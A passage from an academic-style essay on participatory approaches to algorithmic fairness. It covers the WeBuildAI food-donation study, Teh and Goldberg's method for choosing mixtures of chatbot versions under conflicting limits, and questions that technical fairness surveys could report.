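In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had participants build the decision rule. The researchers spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors modelled their own priorities by choosing between pairs of possible recipients, and some also wrote explicit scores for factors such as travel time and poverty.

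For each donation, 23 such models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are m recipients, the one a model ranks first gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. The recipient with the most points overall comes first. A staff member sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

Participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were three staff members and eight recipient organisations, so each staff member had about five times as much voting power as each recipient organisation.

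Lee and colleagues tested the combined model on 1,760 past donations. Under the staff's own decisions, the half of the organisations that received the least got about 5% of donations. The model would have raised that share to about 20% and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Picking recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, but the model would also have sent more of it to poorer areas. These results are encouraging, although they come from a simulation.

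The people who eat the food have the most at stake, but they had no vote. Lee and colleagues give the practical reasons that the nonprofit had no contact details for them and that they knew little about how the service worked. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead.

How participants were asked also seemed to influence their answers. According to *WeBuildAI*, many found choosing between pairs emotional because it made them think of real organisations. One said that writing explicit rules felt "robotic". The same person could therefore end up with two different models, and the researchers let participants choose the one that represented them better.

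### When no policy satisfies everyone

*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) studies what a developer should do when people's limits conflict. In its example, the developer can send each conversation to either of two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version's rates are 0.9% and 3%. A customer accepts refusals of up to 10%, so at most 58% of conversations can go to the cautious version. A regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%, which requires sending at least 75% to the cautious version, so no mixture satisfies both.

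If the developer picks the mixture that the fewest people reject, missing the customer's limit by two points counts the same as missing it by five. Adding up the shortfalls counts a tenth of a point of harmful replies the same as a tenth of a point of refusals, though the harmful replies may be more serious. Teh and Goldberg instead measure how far a mixture is from the boundary between the mixtures a person accepts and those the person rejects. The developer can then minimise the average distance or put more weight on the largest distances.

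This puts everyone's complaints on a common scale, but equal distances needn't be equally bad. The method also gives the regulator's cap no special status in this example, whereas an account of acceptable unfairness would apply legal limits first. A further problem is that a lender that mixed two models this way would decide some identical applications differently by chance.

The participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describe fairness in their own words before turning it into measurable criteria, which leaves room for concerns that no standard metric covers. *Fair Agents* (2026) proposes using voting rules to combine stakeholders' concerns in personalised recommendations, and plans to compare these rules with mediation by a language model. Voting rules make each party's influence traceable but don't explain a result in words, while language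 models do the reverse. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) recommends that designers of job-matching systems compare several voting methods, monitor drift in the system's policy, and study how fair people find the recommendations.

The table compares three of these methods with the study in which Lin Luo and colleagues asked people in Glasgow for limits.

| Requirement | Yaghini and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Lin Luo and colleagues | Teh and Goldberg |
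|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement | Crowdworkers | Four groups, but not the people who eat the food | Potential loan applicants | Left to the developer |
| What they judge | Outcomes | Who should get a donation | Outcomes | Mixtures of systems |
| Metric and unit | A new metric without a limit | A ranking without a limit | A metric and limit for each attribute | Each person's own hidden limit |
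| Alternative | Missing | Past decisions by staff | Missing | Other mixtures |
| Cause | Excluded | Missing | Causal graphs on screen, but no limits for different causes | Missing |
| Stakes | Benefit to each defendant | Recipients' needs | One credit scenario | Missing |
| What people knew | Included future reoffending | They saw their own and other groups' models | Explanations of metrics, but not the cost of a strict limit | Missing |
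| Combining answers | Two rules | Weighted Borda rule | Missing | Main subject |
| Limits nobody can waive | Discussed, left for later | Discussed, left for later | Missing | Missing |
| Contest and revision | Missing | Participants could retrain their models | One chance to reorder priorities | Missing |

The cause of the disparity is omitted most consistently, even though several ethical theories treat it as decisive. The four also give affected people no lasting way to challenge the result.

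Filling in the missing rows might not be enough. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) examines an algorithm that assigns students to schools, and argues that collecting and combining individual preferences cannot by itself make the governance of algorithms democratic. For example, a parent who thinks the city has too few good schools can't say so by ranking the existing ones. Similarly, an applicant who thinks the lender should ignore income can't say that by setting a limit on the gap.

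### What technical surveys could report

A technical survey doesn't have to solve these problems, but it could show where each method leaves them open. It could record the answers to five questions about every method it covers:

- Who chose the metric, and whose judgement supports the choice?
- What disparity did the researchers accept, in what unit, and where did that threshold come from?
- Which groups did they compare, and did anyone from those groups have a say?
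- How did each group's results change, as well as the gap between them?
- What did the researchers assume about the cause of the disparity?

This would take little extra work, because anyone writing a survey reads the papers anyway. Hort and colleagues already recorded the metrics and datasets in the publications they collected. If the five questions took ten minutes per paper, all 341 publications would take about 57 hours. Answers to the fourth question would also reveal levelling down, which a smaller gap can hide.

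Many of the answers would be "not stated", and readers would learn something from that. For example, the entry for the three Mastercard researchers would show that they named no source for their cut-off of 0.1. Readers could then see that the number was a convention and would have less reason to copy it.

When a method does rest on people's judgements, the entry should be specific about who made them and what they were judging. If a paper justifies demographic parity by citing the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, the entry could be "matched the choices of 80% of 100 crowdworkers, recruited from a mostly liberal pool, who compared predictions of reoffending", because "supported by public opinion" would be misleading. A lender reading the fuller entry would realise that the evidence didn't concern loans or applicants.

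Asking for this information could encourage a new form of the "fairwashing" that Regoli and colleagues warn of, in which an organisation picks a convenient approach to make its system look ethical. For example, a developer could poll 20 satisfied customers and report that affected people had approved the threshold. Technical surveys can make this harder by including how the developer chose the respondents, what it told them and whether they could have rejected the system.
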